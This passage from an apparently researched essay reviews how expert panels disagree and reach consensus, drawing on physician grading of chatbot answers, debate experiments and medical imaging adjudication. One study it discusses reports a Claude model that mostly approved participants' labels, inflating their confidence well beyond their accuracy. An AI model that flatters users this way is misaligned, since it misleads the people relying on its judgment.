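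Borgohain and Mariathas emphasise that the kind of uncertainty explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. That figure understates the effect, because single yes-or-no events are hard to predict even when their causes are known. If cases with reducible uncertainty had split only 13.2% of the time, about 500 of the roughly 1,640 splits (31%) in this part of the data would not have occurred.

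That estimate assumes that missing information caused the whole difference. But physicians may have graded incomplete conversations against different criteria, such as whether the chatbot asked for more details, and the comparison did not adjust for this. Differences between criteria explain about 4% of the variation in disagreement across the full dataset, so they could account for some or all of the effect. An experiment that adds the missing facts to some conversations and not to others would show how much of the difference missing information causes.

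The absence of an effect for medical ambiguity does not show that principled disagreement is rare, because uncertainty about the medicine is different from disagreement about standards. Physicians may all agree that the evidence on a treatment is inconclusive, and all pass a chatbot that says so. They may also agree on every fact about a feverish child and still disagree about how cautious a chatbot should be.

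HealthBench provides only weak evidence about whether physicians disagree because their standards differ. Borgohain and Mariathas used three language models to classify the wording of its criteria as factual, procedural or normative (calling for a value judgment). Physicians disagreed slightly more when the wording was more normative, but wording and length together explained only 1.2% of the variation. The language models also often disagreed about which wording was normative, which would hide part of any real effect.

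### Experts who judge the same case twice

Repeat ratings can show how much disagreement comes from inconsistency. If an expert's judgments vary independently from one occasion to the next, then

disagreement between two experts = their average disagreement with themselves + disagreement from lasting differences.

In Guan and colleagues' data on eye photographs, doctors disagreed with one another 44.6% of the time and with their own earlier grades 29.3% of the time. Each doctor's own inconsistency therefore accounts for about two-thirds of the disagreement between doctors. Only the remaining 15 points could come from lasting differences between them, principled or not.

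How often pathologists repeat their own diagnoses depends heavily on the case. *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* cites a study in which pathologists re-read breast biopsies months after first diagnosing them. They gave the same diagnosis for 92% of invasive cancers, 84% of cancers confined to the milk ducts, and only 53% of biopsies with atypia (abnormal cells that are not cancer). Borgohain and Mariathas cite another study that found 48% agreement among pathologists on atypia. If the two figures are comparable, pathologists agree with their own earlier diagnoses of atypia only slightly more often than they agree with each other.

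A precise task can produce much more consistent judgments. *Training on PD-L1 scoring in non-small cell lung cancer* reports on pathologists who learned to estimate the share of tumour cells carrying the protein PD-L1. Each pathologist scored the same 15 samples on two days. Their two scores for a sample fell on the same side of a 1% cut-off 95.9% of the time, and of a 50% cut-off 91.4% of the time. With so few samples and such a short gap, some pathologists may have remembered their first answers.

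Evidence for open-ended work is limited. Lin and colleagues asked their experts to rescore some business proposals about three months after first scoring them. Only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, while 37.5% rose and 25% fell by one point. Lin and colleagues don't report how many scores they compared, but the percentages equal 3/8, 3/8 and 2/8, so they could come from as few as eight scores.

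Borgohain and Mariathas draw an analogy with the atypia results to suggest that inconsistency might account for 20% to 40% of their residual. This is a guess, because the share differs so much between invasive cancer and atypia. Consistency also doesn't prove that a judgment is principled, since a physician who wrongly believes that a drug is unsafe for children will fail the same answer every time.

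### A design that separates the causes

A developer can separate error, missing information and differences of standards by changing one thing at a time:

1. **Recruit several experts for each outlook.** Jafari and colleagues recommend asking experts to state their clinical framework before they start. With three outlooks and four experts for each, a researcher can compare disagreement within an outlook to disagreement between outlooks.
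2. **Ask separate questions.** All the experts judge the same answers alone. They estimate how likely the child is to need treatment, and separately judge whether the chatbot was cautious enough.
3. **Add the missing facts at random.** Half of the conversations, chosen by lot, get extra details and clearer instructions. A lower disagreement rate in this half measures the effect of missing information.
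4. **Point out what an expert may have overlooked.** A note might say that the answer lists warning signs in its third paragraph, without revealing how anyone voted. Experts who then change their judgment had probably made an oversight.
5. **Repeat some cases several weeks later.** The experts see the same clarified material and notes, mixed in with new cases.

Existing studies have used parts of this design. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators compared pairs of responses and saw some pairs again after a long delay, with the order reversed. They also judged pairs of identical responses as an attention check. The annotators in *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (2026) coded responses independently, attended a workshop to resolve disagreements, and then coded independently again. Written notes are better than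 a workshop for identifying why a judgment changed, because a workshop clarifies the task and also lets annotators influence one another.

Suppose the results for the fever panel were as follows.

| Measurement | Rate | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Two physicians disagree about the original cases | 30% | |
| They disagree after getting the missing facts and clearer instructions | 22% | 8 points came from missing information |
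| They disagree after reading notes on what they may have overlooked | 17% | 5 points came from oversights |
| A physician disagrees with her own earlier judgment of the clarified case | 10% | 10 points came from inconsistency |
| Disagreement left over | 7% | Lasting differences |

Differences in standards account for at most the last 7 points, because some of those points may come from lasting false beliefs. The physicians' estimates of the child's risk help identify such beliefs. If two physicians give the same estimate but disagree about whether the chatbot was cautious enough, they probably have different standards. If their estimates differ, the developer can check them against what happened to similar children.

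Another test is to compare physicians by the outlooks they stated at the start. If physicians with the same outlook disagree as often as physicians with different outlooks, the stated outlooks do not explain the remaining disagreement.

The repeat ratings require little extra expert time. If each of the 12 physicians judged 25 cases a second time, the developer would have 300 repeats, enough to measure a 10% rate of self-disagreement with a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points. At two minutes per answer, the repeats would take 10 hours in total.

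## Whether discussion makes panels more accurate or only more unanimous

An expert who changes her rating after a discussion may have found a mistake, as Physician D did, or merely given in to the majority. To tell the two apart, researchers need questions with known answers, so they can check whether discussion makes experts' ratings more accurate or only more alike.

### Seeing other people's estimates

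Jan Lorenz and colleagues published the best-known experiment against sharing judgments in 2011. Students answered the same questions about geography and crime several times, and some of them saw other students' estimates between rounds. These students became more confident and their estimates drew closer together, but as a group they did not become more accurate. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* similarly describes the danger that people can mistake a narrow cluster of estimates for agreement on the truth.

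Individuals can still benefit from seeing what others think. *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour* describes a game in which people in groups of six guessed a proportion and revised their guesses over two more rounds. The median error, on a scale from 0 to 100, fell from 11.9 to 10.0 and then to 9.8.

The two results are compatible. Suppose five physicians estimate how many of 1,000 feverish three-year-olds a hospital admitted, and the true number is 100.

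| What the physicians do | Estimates | Error of the average | Typical physician's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 40, 60, 80, 100, 120 | 20 | 28 |
| All move halfway to the average | 60, 70, 80, 90, 100 | 20 | 20 |
| The same, but the one who is right does not move | 60, 70, 80, 100, 100 | 18 | 18 |
| All move halfway to the one who said 40 | 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 | 40 | 40 |
| All move halfway to the one who said 100 | 70, 80, 90, 100, 110 | 10 | 14 |

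When everyone moves towards the average, the typical physician becomes more accurate but the average doesn't change. The other rows show that influence can also make the average better or much worse. The range of estimates shrinks from 80 to 40 in all four cases, so the developer can't tell from a narrower range which one occurred.

Joshua Becker and colleagues tested this in 2017 by controlling whose estimates each person could see. When everyone had equal influence, the average tended to improve, because people with accurate answers revised them less. When one person was at the centre of the network, the others moved towards that person's estimate, which improved the average only if that estimate lay in the right direction. A senior professor whose opinion everyone on a panel knows could have the same effect. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*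 adds that the outcome depends on how the first estimates are spread.

### Pooled independent diagnoses

Researchers can test independent judgment more strongly in medicine, where they can compare a panel's diagnoses with confirmed outcomes. In 2016, Ralf Kurvers and colleagues did this for breast and skin cancer, combining diagnoses that doctors had made separately. They found that the combined diagnoses could be more accurate than those of the best doctor in the group if the doctors were about equally accurate.

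*Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs* reports that the same condition applies to reading X-rays and MRI scans of the lower back. Larger groups of readers caught a greater share of real problems and cleared a greater share of healthy spines. Groups did better than their average member, but a group whose readers differed widely in accuracy did worse than its best reader.

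Condorcet's jury theorem assumes that everyone is equally accurate. If instead one of three readers is right 90% of the time and the other two 60%, and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right only 79% of the time. That is better than the readers' average of 70%, but the developer would do better to ask the first reader alone if it could identify that reader.

Most of this research uses questions with a few fixed options. In *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians*, Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues (2019) studied physicians' written lists of possible diagnoses, which are closer to ordinary practice. They merged the separate lists into one weighted list. Groups as small as two were more accurate than individual physicians, and accuracy rose with group size up to nine. Groups of non-specialists were also more accurate than individual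 specialists on cases from the specialists' own field.

Open-ended answers are harder to score, though. *Automating hybrid collective intelligence in open-ended medical diagnostics* points out that human experts had to decide whether each diagnosis matched the correct one, and they could disagree about that too.

All these studies compare pooled judgments with individual ones. They show that several independent opinions are better than one, but not that the same doctors would have done worse if they had talked.

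### One-minute debates

Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017) directly compared independent answers with discussion in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*. They asked 5,180 people at a public event eight general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. Everyone first answered alone, with 20 seconds for each question. Groups of five then had one minute to agree on an answer to each of four of the questions. Finally, everyone answered all eight again alone.

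In the 280 groups with complete data, averaging the agreed answers of four groups gave 49% less error than averaging the first answers of all 1,400 members. A second chance to think doesn't explain the improvement, because on questions the groups had not discussed, averaging people's second answers instead of their first reduced the error by less than 3%.

However, the agreed answers of one or two groups were not significantly better than the average first answers of five or ten people. The advantage appeared with three groups. Navajas and colleagues found two changes that help explain this: discussion made the groups' answers less biased, but it also pushed different groups further apart. For an average of several panels,

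expected squared error = bias² + (variance between panels / number of panels).

Suppose the average first answer of a five-person panel has a bias of 10 and a variance of 100, while its agreed answer has a bias of 6 and a variance of 164.

| Number of panels | Squared error, first answers | Squared error, agreed answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 200 |
| 2 | 150 | 118 |
| 4 | 125 | 77 |
| Very many | 100 | 36 |

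Discussion lowers a panel's bias but raises its variance, and with one panel the two effects cancel out. Adding panels reduces the variance but not the bias, so the benefit of discussion grows.

People's private second answers were more accurate on average than the answers their groups had agreed on, though this varied by question. For the same number of people, drawing each person from a different group gave 26% less error than using whole groups, because members of one group tend to share its mistakes.

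Navajas and colleagues repeated the experiment with 100 people in a laboratory and asked how they had reached agreement. Participants gave "We shared arguments and reasoned together" an average rating of 7.7 out of 10, and gave following whoever sounded most confident between 6.0 and 6.9, depending on the question. People may not know how they reached a decision, but the groups in the main experiment were also more accurate than all seven simple rules tested, including averaging and following the most confident member. This suggests that they did more than combine numbers.

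The experiment's main weakness is that its thousands of participants discussed only four questions. They were also lay people estimating numbers, who may have had more to learn from one another than five physicians with similar training would.

Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed experiments on Delphi in 1999 and found that Delphi panels usually did better than both the plain average of first answers and ordinary meetings. They did not find that Delphi was consistently better than other structured procedures. Many of the experiments used students instead of experts, so the results are hard to apply to professional panels.

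Experts may not need to talk to one another if they can read good arguments on both sides. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements about scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft, and one statement in each pair was true. Individual people chose the true statement 41% of the time before reading the debate and 58% afterwards. When a single model argued for an assigned side and answered questions, accuracy didn't improve.

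Carro and colleagues also compared ways for several people to judge a debate, including deliberation and voting. A weighted vote did best, raising accuracy from 46% to 65%. This supports exchanging arguments first and voting separately afterwards, but the five human experiments included only 507 judgments in total, so the differences between procedures are uncertain.

### Separate panels and private votes

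These results conflict less than they seem to. A physician who sees only a colleague's number has reason to doubt her own but can't tell which is right. Hearing the colleague's argument can help her tell, but discussion can also persuade a panel to make a mistake that nobody outside it would make.

A developer with 15 physicians could therefore divide them into three panels of five. As in the IDEA protocol, the members of each panel would vote privately, discuss their reasons, and then vote privately again. One meeting of all 15 would take at least as much of the physicians' time and produce only one discussion. The experiments support each part of this procedure, but they did not test the whole procedure on professional advice.

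Using separate panels also shows how much a verdict depends on who is on the panel. Suppose all three panels reach unanimous verdicts, but two pass the fever answer and one fails it. A developer who had used only the panel that failed it would have recorded a unanimous "fail", even though most other panels might pass the answer.

### Disagreements that crowd workers could resolve

People who disagree about a label can't settle on an answer in between, as they can when estimating a number, because labels are categories. *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement* (Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues, 2018) compared two labelling tasks. In one, online workers decided whether product reviews were sarcastic, a term with no agreed definition. In the other, they decided whether a sentence expressed that a person had lived or died in a place. Written guidelines defined these relations, and 25 of the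 40 sentences had a known answer.

Workers labelled the texts alone and then joined groups of three, each with one dissenter. They exchanged written arguments in two rounds and privately chose a final label, with "irresolvable" as an option. Two small control groups reconsidered their labels without discussion. One group of 26 people saw who had disagreed with them, and the other, of 24, saw nothing new.

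On the sentences with known answers, accuracy improved only for workers who had a discussion, not for those who merely learned that others disagreed. The measure may slightly overstate the benefit of discussion, because it left out labels that workers changed to "irresolvable". If workers made that change mainly on sentences they would otherwise have got wrong, measured accuracy would rise even if their judgment had not improved.

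Schaekermann and colleagues also asked workers why they had disagreed. Other things being equal, the odds of reaching agreement were about a ninth as high when everyone in a group called the case subjective, and about a quarter as high when everyone blamed a vague definition or contradictory evidence, compared with groups where nobody gave that reason. This supports the distinction between mistakes and differences of standards. But workers gave these explanations after the discussion, so some may have called a case subjective because they had failed to agree on it.

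Groups that reached agreement were more likely to be right if they attributed their disagreement to missing context, and less likely if they thought the case needed more expertise. This is plausible because discussion can expose an unfounded assumption but cannot supply knowledge that nobody in the group has. These estimates come from few cases and are imprecise.

Schaekermann and colleagues conclude that their procedure discouraged groupthink, because groups adopted the original majority's label only about half the time. This is weak evidence, since the other half includes groups that never agreed as well as groups that sided with the dissenter. The split could therefore be even if dissenters seldom persuaded anyone. Workers also had a financial reason to conform, because they had been promised a bonus for each case on which the whole group chose the correct answer.

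### Language models as discussion partners

Gathering several people at once is difficult, so Khadar, Runningen and colleagues (2025), in *Wisdom of the Crowd, Without the Crowd*, replaced the human partners with a language model. They instructed Claude 3 Haiku to question people Socratically, asking for evidence and probing their assumptions without supplying outside facts. Each of 133 participants labelled one review and one sentence from the 2018 study, discussed both with the model, and labelled them again.

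On the sentences with known answers, accuracy rose from 53.5% to 64.8%. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

| Correct answer | Judgments | Right before discussion | Right after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation expressed | 26 | 18 | 17 |
| Relation not expressed | 45 | 20 | 29 |
| Total | 71 | 38 | 46 |

The whole gain came from sentences that did not express the relation. Someone who answered "not expressed" every time would have got 45 right, one fewer than the participants. The model may have pushed people toward that answer, since Khadar and colleagues report that its responses sometimes wrongly required a sentence to state the relation explicitly. But if participants had merely become stricter, they should have lost more than one right answer in the first row. The improvement is probably partly real, though it amounts to eight judgments.

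Khadar and colleagues compare their result with the 2018 data, in which they found a small rise, from 47.2% to 48.9%. The comparison is unreliable because nobody assigned people to the two studies at random, and the 2018 figures include some labels that workers never discussed.

The model reduced the need to coordinate participants, but not the time they spent on each item. Participants spent about 15 minutes labelling and discussing two items, or nearly eight minutes each. The 2018 workers spent about an hour on ten items, or six minutes each, but had to return at set times over an afternoon.

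More worryingly, confidence rose much more than accuracy. Participants were "very sure" of 58% of their labels before the conversation and 85% afterwards. These figures include the sarcasm task, where only 6% of labels changed. The most common kind of message from the model was approval of the participant's label, and one participant called the experience "an echo chamber". A developer who weights labels by confidence should use the ratings from before such a conversation.

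*Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) went further and simulated both sides of a discussion. Two education experts had separately labelled 825 things that tutors said, choosing from 30 labels such as "giving a hint". They disagreed on 336 and later settled each disagreement by discussion. In the simulation, two copies of GPT-4o, each given one expert's original label, debated for up to ten rounds.

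The simulated debates matched the experts' consensus in 52.1% of cases, or 47.6% when each copy also had a persona based on the expert's doctoral thesis. If the experts always settled on one of their two original labels, choosing between those labels by coin toss would match the consensus half the time. The models failed to agree in 38 debates without personas and 36 with them, and these debates were counted as wrong. Leaving them out raises the figures to 59% and 53%. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones might do better.

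The copies had the experts' labels but not their reasons, so they had to invent the arguments. In a later test, the same experts labelled 120 disputed examples and explained their choices, and a newer model used these explanations to rewrite the labelling instructions. Language models following the new instructions matched the experts' consensus 64.9% of the time, compared with 57.8% for instructions that the experts had revised themselves over six months of weekly discussions. Real reasons therefore seem to help, unlike the simulated ones, but the experts wrote theirs after those discussions, so their explanations may contain much of what they had learned from each other.

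In panels made up entirely of language models, Carro and colleagues found no group procedure that significantly improved the judges' accuracy. When similar judges deliberated, those in a correct minority gave up their answer more often than those in a mistaken minority adopted the right one, even when the correct minority had been more confident. Diverse panels showed the opposite pattern.

### Agreement on questions without a known answer

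He and colleagues measured the models against the experts' consensus, which may be wrong, so a model that departed from it could have been right. The same uncertainty applies to any panel whose discussions produce the only available answer.

In *Expert Disagreement in Sequential Labeling*, by Schaekermann, Law and colleagues, three sleep technologists separately classified 1,920 half-minute recordings by stage of sleep, then discussed 30 on which they had disagreed. They could declare a case irresolvable, but they reached a unanimous decision on all 30. These decisions often differed from the original majority vote (kappa 0.54). One technologist's first answers matched the final decisions barely more often than chance would predict (kappa 0.02). Without known correct answers, we cannot tell whether that technologist was the least accurate of the three or merely the least persuasive.

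Discussion could correct some of the technologists' disagreements, such as those caused by different display settings that changed how the signals looked. But other recordings contained more than one stage of sleep, and the experts had to choose a single label, so their unanimity doesn't mean that label was correct. The crowd workers' results also suggest that agreement doesn't show a label is correct. Once the stated causes of disagreement were taken into account, groups were no less likely to agree about sarcasm than about relations defined by written guidelines.

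These experiments therefore can't show that discussion improves judgments about how cautious a chatbot should be, because those judgments have no true value to check against. The result on the Eiffel Tower question doesn't show that a panel will choose a better standard after discussion, or that Physician E is wrong if she ends up alone.

A developer can still test whether discussion improves the physicians' estimates of the child's risk. It can also run separate panels to see whether different physicians reach the same standard, and ask each physician again in private a few weeks later. If E agreed to a 7 in the meeting but gives the answer a 2 alone, the developer should record a dissent.

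## What adjudicated panels have done for medical AI

Developers of medical imaging software dealt with divided panels before today's chatbots existed. They have compared several ways of settling disagreements between specialists, and in a few studies they could check the result against tissue samples or a better scan.

### Three ways to settle a disputed image

*Grader variability and the importance of reference standards for evaluating machine learning* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) describes three common procedures. Suppose three specialists look at a photograph of a retina, and two see nothing wrong but the third notices a small haemorrhage.

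- **Majority of independent readers:** The label is "no disease", and the third specialist's discovery has no effect.
- **Senior arbiter:** Two specialists grade the image, and a senior colleague decides if they differ. If the two who saw nothing happen to be the pair, the image never reaches the arbiter. Otherwise the label depends on the arbiter's eye and the arbiter's standard.
- **Discussion to full consensus:** All three grade the image alone and then discuss it because their grades differ. The third specialist can point to the haemorrhage.

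Discussion takes the most expert time, and using an arbiter usually takes the least because most images need only two readings. In all of these procedures, no one reviews an image again if the first readers agree, so a mistake they all make becomes part of the reference standard.

### The eye-photograph panel of 2017

Krause and colleagues compared majority voting with discussion for grading diabetic retinopathy, the eye disease that Guan and colleagues also studied. Three retina specialists each graded the photographs alone, then discussed every image on which they differed until they agreed. Three general ophthalmologists graded the same photographs without joining the discussion. The specialists' consensus on 1,813 gradable images was the reference standard.

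| Grader | Share of moderate or worse disease found | Share of other images correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Single retina specialists | 74.4% to 82.1% | 99.1% to 99.3% |
| Majority of the three specialists | 88.1% | 99.4% |
| Single ophthalmologists | 74.9% to 76.4% | 97.5% to 99.1% |
| Majority of the three ophthalmologists | 83.8% | 98.1% |

The specialists' majority missed 25 of the 210 images with moderate or worse disease, grading 22 of those 25 as showing no disease. Discussion changed the majority's grade on 113 images, about 6% of the total, and raised it on 97 of them. Grades could have risen because specialists pointed out lesions their colleagues had overlooked, or because they tended to defer to the most cautious panelist. No second test of the eye was available to distinguish between these explanations.

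The table also overstates the specialists' performance, because each of them helped make the consensus they were judged against. The ophthalmologists' figures don't have this problem.

If the three specialists had missed disease independently at the rates shown, their majority would have found about 87% of it, close to the actual 88.1%. The misses therefore look more like lapses of attention than a shared blind spot. But the figures would not show a blind spot common to all three, because images they all graded as healthy counted as healthy. From independent lapses alone, all three would miss about 1% of diseased images, and lesions that are hard for everyone to see would raise that share.

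A retina specialist reviewed the 193 images on which the ophthalmologists' majority differed from the consensus. Missed microaneurysms (tiny bulges in the blood vessels) explained 36% of the differences. Another 20% were disputes over artefacts, such as marks from dust on the camera lens. These are mostly errors that a second look can correct.

A further 16% concerned whether a spot was a microaneurysm or a haemorrhage, which can determine whether the disease is mild or moderate. The specialists found gaps in the written definitions and agreed on tighter ones. All three said afterwards that they had been more precise than doctors usually are in the clinic. An ophthalmologist could therefore be counted as wrong for not following a rule that the panel had only just worked out.

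Discussion also revealed that the specialists were applying different standards, which a vote would have hidden. They were looking for fatty deposits near the centre of the retina, a sign of the swelling called macular oedema. Some counted deposits up to two disc diameters from the centre (the optic disc is where the nerve leaves the eye), while the protocol allowed only one. The panel regraded the test images by the narrower rule, but the grades on the images used to tune the network still followed the wider one.

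### The consensus labels and the network

Krause and colleagues used about 1.67 million training images, none of which the panel adjudicated. The panel gave consensus grades to 3,737 other images, 0.22% as many as in the training set. The researchers used these images for tuning, choosing settings such as image resolution and learning rate by checking which worked best on them.

They then compared their new network with an earlier one on the separate test images by measuring each network's AUC for detecting moderate or worse disease.

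| Test labels | Earlier network | Earlier network with sharper images | Full new network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists' majority | 0.952 | 0.978 | 0.986 |
| Specialists' consensus | 0.942 | 0.960 | 0.986 |

The paper presents the rise from 0.942 to 0.986 as evidence that a small set of adjudicated grades can substantially improve an algorithm. But sharper images alone account for 0.018 of the 0.044 rise. The full network also had more training data, a newer architecture and a longer search for good settings, and it combined the predictions of ten separately trained models. Nobody tuned the same network on majority labels for comparison, so adjudication could account for most of the remaining 0.026 or almost none of it. A developer could measure its contribution by tuning two copies of one network, one on majority labels and one on consensus labels, and testing both against another panel.

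The evidence that adjudication improves *testing* is better. When the network also had to detect mild disease, raising the image resolution improved its AUC by less than 0.01 against the majority labels, but from 0.952 to 0.984 against the consensus labels. A real improvement is plausible, because a microaneurysm may fill one pixel or less of a small image and about seven pixels of the larger one. By majority vote, the specialists had graded 58 of the 125 mild cases as healthy. If a network learned to see the microaneurysms in those cases, the majority labels would count its detections as errors, and its developers might conclude that sharper images were not worth using.

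The network is long out of date, but the approach to labelling has lasted better. Developers train on cheap labels and keep expensive ones for the much smaller sets they use to choose and test a model.

### Shared grades in the Thai screening study

Raumviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Learning vs. Human Graders for Classifying Severity Levels of Diabetic Retinopathy*, tested the same algorithm on 25,326 gradable images from Thailand's national screening programme and compared it with the 13 regional graders who did this work, a mix of ophthalmologists and trained nurses or technicians. The algorithm found 97% of cases of moderate or worse disease, while the graders found 74%, with individual graders ranging from 41% to 95%. The algorithm also raised more false alarms. It correctly cleared 95.7% of the other images, and the graders cleared 98.2%.

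For adjudication, two retina specialists first graded each image separately, then took turns revising their grades with each other's grades and comments in view. If they still disagreed after each had graded the image three times, a senior specialist decided.

To save time, the specialists adjudicated only the images on which the algorithm and the local grader disagreed about referable disease (moderate or worse), plus a random sample of about 5% of the images on which the two agreed. For the rest, the shared grade counted as correct. This design, called *discrepant analysis*, tends to make both the algorithm and the grader look more accurate than they are, because a case they both miss counts as a healthy eye that both got right.

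The sample suggests that the effect could be large. When the specialists checked images that both graders had marked as moderate or worse disease, they agreed 96.3% of the time. But the two graders had agreed on referable disease in only about 60 of every 1,000 images, so a few missed cases among the other 940 would matter a great deal. If the specialists had found 20 there, for example, they would have added about a third to the 60.

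| | Algorithm | Local graders |
|---|---|---|
| Share of disease found, as reported | 97% | 74% |
| Share found if both missed 20 more cases per 1,000 shared grades | 78% | 60% |

The calculation works backwards from the reported figures. If every case was found by at least one of the two, then both found 97% + 74% − 100%, or 71%, of the cases. The 60 shared cases are therefore 71% of about 85 counted cases, and 20 more would bring the total to 105. The 20 is an assumption, and some of the specialists' corrections may have been to shared false alarms. But Raumviboonsuk and colleagues say that most of the discrepancies were ambiguous and that the specialists leaned towards calling disease.

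The algorithm would still have found more disease than the local graders whatever the true number of cases, because cases that both missed lower both figures by the same proportion. The study is therefore stronger evidence for this comparison than for the claim that the algorithm found 97% of the disease. The random sample was a sensible precaution, and a developer could use it to correct the estimates as well as to check the labels.

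### Remote panels and chest X-rays

Bringing three specialists together in person is expensive. *Remote Tool-Based Adjudication for Grading Diabetic Retinopathy* (Schaekermann, Hammel et al., 2019) compared in-person meetings with an online system in which specialists reviewed disputed images in their own time. Two online panels discussed only the severity grade, and two others also filled in a rubric of the features they saw. All four panels' final grades closely matched the in-person grades, with kappas from 0.92 to 0.96, and the panels with the rubric reached consensus in fewer rounds.

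This is some of the best evidence that adjudicated labels can be reproduced. A developer who repeats the procedure with another panel should get nearly the same labels, at least for a condition with a detailed grading scale. The panels could still share mistakes, since retina specialists have similar training and all looked at the same kind of photograph.

Anna Majkowska and colleagues at Google took a similar approach to chest X-rays in 2020. Three radiologists reviewed each test image and discussed disagreements anonymously online, so that a senior colleague's opinion would not carry extra weight. Their network looked for collapsed lungs, opacities, fractures, and nodules or masses. Its 657,954 training labels came from cheaper sources, mainly software that extracted findings from written radiology reports.

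Panels labelled both of the study's test sets, but the AUC for nodules and masses was 0.72 on images from a hospital network and 0.91 on a public collection. A careful reference standard makes each figure more trustworthy, but it doesn't make a result from one set of patients apply to another. The researchers also released their panel labels for 4,374 of the public images, so other developers can test against the same standard.

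### Disputes that sleep specialists could not settle

The retina panels had to produce a grade for every disputed image, but the panels in *Understanding Expert Disagreement in Medical Data Analysis through Structured Adjudication* (Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues, 2019) could finish without agreeing. In that study, 36 sleep technologists worked in 12 panels of three. Each panel classified one patient's overnight recordings, including brain waves (EEG), into five stages of sleep, half a minute at a time.

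The experts first worked alone, then took turns reviewing each disputed segment under pseudonyms. For every decision, they had to cite at least one of 36 rules based on the official scoring guidelines and state how far the evidence met it. They initially disagreed on 4,543 of 10,349 segments (44%). After each expert had reviewed the disputed segments once, they still disagreed on 1,667 of them (37%), and full agreement had risen to 84% of all segments.

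The strongest predictor of whether a dispute would survive discussion was disagreement about particular features of the signal. When some experts cited slow waves and others didn't, the odds of the dispute surviving were about 170 times as high. Schaekermann and colleagues conclude that such features explain persistent disagreement better than the experts' backgrounds do.

The method itself produces part of this result. Slow waves are the defining mark of deep sleep, so an expert who classifies a segment as deep sleep will cite a rule that mentions them, and a colleague who chooses a lighter stage will probably cite a different rule. The "disagreement about slow waves" may therefore mostly repeat the disagreement about the stage. To avoid this, researchers would have to ask the experts to list the features they see before choosing a stage.

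The findings about background are uncertain for another reason. Panels that mixed experts with more and less than five years of experience had about twice the odds of an initial dispute, after adjusting for other factors. But each panel had the same mix of experience for every segment it judged, so the comparison was between only 12 panels, not 10,349 independent cases. One unusually divided panel could have produced much of the effect.

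When experts had applied different frequency filters to the signal, the odds of an initial disagreement were about 1.7 times as high, and the odds that it would remain after discussion were 2.3 times as high. These experts were in effect looking at different pictures, and a developer can test whether this contributes to disagreement by giving everyone the same display settings.

The way the experts met may matter too. In Schaekermann and colleagues' earlier in-person sessions, the three technologists settled all 30 of the segments they discussed. But they had unlimited time and a hand-picked set of cases, so this result is only loosely comparable with the larger study's. The researchers noticed that dominant members and those who seemed most expert sometimes swayed the others in such sessions, so they hid names in the larger study.

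Some labels also depended on the labels of neighbouring segments. In three of the 30 in-person cases, the experts no longer disagreed once they had settled an earlier segment. A developer who counts these as separate corrections will overestimate how much independent evidence the panel supplied.

Adjudication changed the estimated share of patients' sleep spent in the rapid-eye-movement (REM) stage by between −7.5 and +1.4 percentage points. Doctors use that share when they assess several disorders. The experts trusted the adjudicated record more than their own first attempt, but no independent measure of sleep stage exists to show whether it was more accurate.

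### Panels checked against tissue or a better scan

Extracted teeth allow a stricter test because researchers can cut them open to check for decay. In 2025, Klein, Büttner and colleagues, in *From inconsistent annotations to ground truth*, asked five dentists to look for decay in images of 522 extracted teeth, then cut the teeth open and examined them under a microscope. Of 1,007 surfaces, 637 were sound, 280 had decay only in the enamel, and 90 had decay that reached the dentine underneath.

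They compared four ways of combining the dentists' labels: a majority vote, the Dawid-Skene model, a weighted vote, and multi-annotator competence estimation (MACE). The weighted vote used 60 surfaces with known answers to estimate how reliable each dentist was, much as Cooke uses seed questions. MACE assumes that each annotator either gives the true label or answers without regard to it, which is close to the know-or-guess idea in cultural consensus theory. The scores below are AUCs for X-rays. For one dentist's labels, the AUC is the average of the share of surfaces of that kind that the dentist correctly identified and the share of other surfaces that the dentist correctly excluded.

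| Method | Sound surfaces | Enamel decay | Dentine decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median dentist | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| Majority vote | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| Weighted vote | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Dawid-Skene | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| MACE | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.88 |

Oddly, a majority vote did worse than the median dentist. One dentist found only 4% of the enamel decay, but a single weak member usually can't make a vote of five much worse. The result is probably due to Klein and colleagues testing the methods on many resampled versions of their data, which they acknowledge may have over-represented some annotators. A panel that includes the weakest dentist two or three times would vote badly. If so, the first two rows are not comparable, and the table makes majority voting look worse than it is.

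Klein and colleagues report that MACE's advantage over the other three methods on X-rays was statistically significant. But the p-values seem to come from comparing resampled results, and a researcher can make such p-values as small as desired by resampling more often. The 95% intervals overlap heavily. On sound surfaces, they run from 0.54 to 0.79 for the majority vote and from 0.61 to 0.80 for MACE. The ranking is therefore only a reasonable guess for similar data.

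The histology shows more clearly that all the methods were limited. The median dentist found only 46% of the enamel decay on X-rays, and the best way of combining five dentists still gave an AUC of only 0.73. When Klein and colleagues combined labels from X-rays with labels from images made by shining near-infrared light through the tooth, Dawid-Skene's AUC rose from 0.67 to 0.74 for enamel decay and from 0.82 to 0.90 for dentine decay. Adding this second source of information helped that model more than any change of voting rule reliably could. The dentists were not allowed to confer, so the study can't show whether discussion would have found more decay.

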